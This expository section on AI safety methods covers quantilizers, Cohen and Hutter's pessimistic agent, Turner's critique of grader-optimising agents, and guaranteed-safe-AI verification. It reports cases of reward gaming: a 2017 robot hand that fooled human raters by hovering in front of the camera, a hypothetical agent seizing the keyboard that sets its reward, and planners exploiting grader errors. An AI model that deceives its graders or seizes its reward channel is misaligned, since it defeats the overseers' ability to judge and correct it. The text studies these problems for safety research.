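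*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a formal model, that a sufficiently capable system that maximises a stated reward causes a catastrophe unless its designers specify that reward in an astronomical amount of detail. The paper also proves that, however little detail the designers can give, some stated reward would improve on the present state of affairs if they limited the system's capabilities enough. The proof establishes that a suitable reward and limit exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them.

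*Quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015, are one way to limit optimisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, described the method in an announcement, *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, such as how likely a person would be to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected value and picks one at random from the top fraction q, for example the top 10%.

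If a system samples only from the top fraction q of a base distribution of actions, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the system sampled from the whole distribution. That limit is ten times for the top 10% and a hundred times for the top 1%. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, as long as harmful actions are rare enough in the base distribution.

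The earlier example with 1,000 crossings shows the effect. Ten of them are unfamiliar sprints that are worse than the others but have much noisier predictions. Suppose the base distribution makes all 1,000 equally likely.

| Method | Chance of choosing a sprint | Limit from the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any crossing at random | 1% | 1% |
| Pick at random from the top 10% | about 2.4% | 10% |
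| Pick at random from the top 1% | about 23% | 100% |
| Take the highest prediction | 92% | 100% |

Picking at random from the top 10% avoids nearly all the harm in this example, but the example favors the method because no crossing is better than the familiar ones. If one of the thousand routes were excellent, a planner picking at random from the top hundred would take it at most 1% of the time.

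*Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that designers would be likely to keep lowering q, because performance seems to improve even as the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it changes itself or builds other systems. In response to a similar worry, MIRI says that building a maximiser may be a bizarre action under the base distribution and therefore unlikely, though not impossible.

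The guarantee covers a single decision. If the coffee robot makes ten choices, each from the top 10%, a harmful sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. If the base distribution comes from a learned imitator of people, it may give harmful actions more probability than people do, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem suggests that this will happen in unfamiliar situations. A very accurate imitator may predict a single action with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer almost no other actions to choose from.

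### Assuming the worst about the unprecedented

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, turn the pessimism of offline learning into a safety proposal for much more capable systems. Their idealized agent works as follows:

1. Keep a list of possible world models, each with a probability, and update the probabilities as observations come in.
2. Take the most probable models until together they cover a fraction β of the total probability, such as 95%.
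3. Find the policy whose return is highest in the worst of these models.
4. Compare this with what a trusted mentor, such as a person, might achieve. If the mentor might do much better, let the mentor choose the action.

Suppose the coffee robot has never gone down the stairs. One of its possible models is a twin of the true one, which makes the same predictions until the robot takes the stairs and then predicts zero reward forever. While the robot stays upstairs, it can't observe any evidence against the twin. If β is high enough, the twin remains among the models in step 2, so any plan that uses the stairs has a worst-case return of zero. The robot therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

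The designers never had to mention stairs. The same reasoning applies to any event that has not happened before, provided that it is simple enough for one of the models to describe. Cohen and Hutter proved that the chance of the agent ever being the first to cause such an event is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the probability that the agent gave the twin at the start. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of 0.99999999.

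The proposal also covers some mistakes about the reward, because these world models predict rewards as well as states. Cohen and Hutter give an informal example in which a person types in the agent's reward. Two models fit the data: in one, the reward is whatever number someone types, and in the other, it depends on how satisfied the person is. Taking over the keyboard would earn a high reward in the first model and a low one in the second, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent has no reason to do it. Penalties such as MOPO's don't protect against this, because they take the stated reward as given.

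The agent can be cautious and still useful. Over time, it performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between heads and tails, even though heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

Cohen and Hutter state the main limits themselves. Nobody can run the agent except with very simple models. Its list of models has to include the true world. The performance guarantees hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes. The theorem also treats good and bad events alike, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster would avoid an equally simple unprecedented cure unless the mentor produced one first. The theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing the disaster.

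Cohen and colleagues later applied the same idea to imitation. Their proposed imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. An action that the person would never take therefore keeps zero probability, however hard a reward-maximising system optimises. This method also has no practical version yet. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every plausible explanation of the data. That argument would be hard to make because ensemble members share errors.

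### Goals that invite a search for errors

In the 2022 essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objects to building systems in which one part searches for the plan that another part, the grader, will rate highest. Turner argues that the first part is then searching for inputs that fool the grader. A better grader makes those inputs harder to find, but the system is still built to search for them.

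Turner illustrates the alternative with two imaginary children. One cares about doing whatever their mother would judge to be hard work, and so has a reason to mislead her. The other cares about working hard. This child also makes and compares plans, but does so to get work done, and has no use for a plan that would only impress someone.

In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand behaved somewhat like the first child. Researchers trained it to grasp objects, using people's judgements of short video clips as the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. This made the judgements more accurate, but the reward still came from them.

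One commenter on the essay objected that people will want the benefits of planning, so somebody has to find out how to make it safe. Turner replied that the problem comes from designing a system to optimise a grader's output rather than from planning itself. Because such a system doesn't value what the grader is meant to measure, the grader has to be robust to every plan the search can produce.

A more serious criticism is that training can instil the wrong value as easily as it can produce a faulty grader. If the people training a robot sometimes reward it for a cup that only looks full, it may come to value cups that look full and use all its planning ability to pursue them. Considering only a few plans doesn't solve the problem either, because something has to select those plans. Turner answers that a value can be slightly off without disaster, because the system has no motive to look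 for cases where its own value goes wrong. That seems to describe the two children correctly, but nobody has a reliable way to train a system like the second child, and the dispute rests more on thought experiments than on measurements.

The coffee robot's planner has the structure that Turner warns about. Its world model and reward together act as the grader, and it searches for whatever they rate highest. The remedies in earlier sections mostly make the grader's errors harder to exploit or limit the search, but the planner is still searching for whatever the grader rates highest.

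### Proving that a plan is safe

Other proposals would use a world model to check an AI system's behaviour before it is allowed to act. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a general version called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that must prove that the system's behaviour meets the specification in the model. An outside party could then check the proof without trusting the AI system.

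Verifying plans has an advantage over ranking them by predicted return. A plan either passes or fails, so a planner that only has to pass gains nothing by raising its predicted safety further. But the proof applies only to the model. Suppose the verifier proves that a crossing of 100 steps has at most a 1% chance of a spill. If the model has a one-step error of 0.01, as in the example for the simulation lemma, the real chance could be as high as 64%. To keep it below 2%, the error at each step would have to be about a hundred times smaller in every state that the crossing might reach.

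Search makes this harder. If a planner proposes thousands of plans and keeps the most rewarding one that passes, it will tend to select plans that pass because the model is wrong, much as it selected overrated sprints. The verifier could require a plan to be safe in every plausible model instead of in one, which is close to what Cohen and Hutter's agent does. Both approaches need the true world to be among the models considered, and fewer useful plans will pass as that set of models grows.

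The specification can also be wrong. A verifier that proves only that no coffee is spilled would pass a robot that steps back and forth all day and never delivers any coffee.
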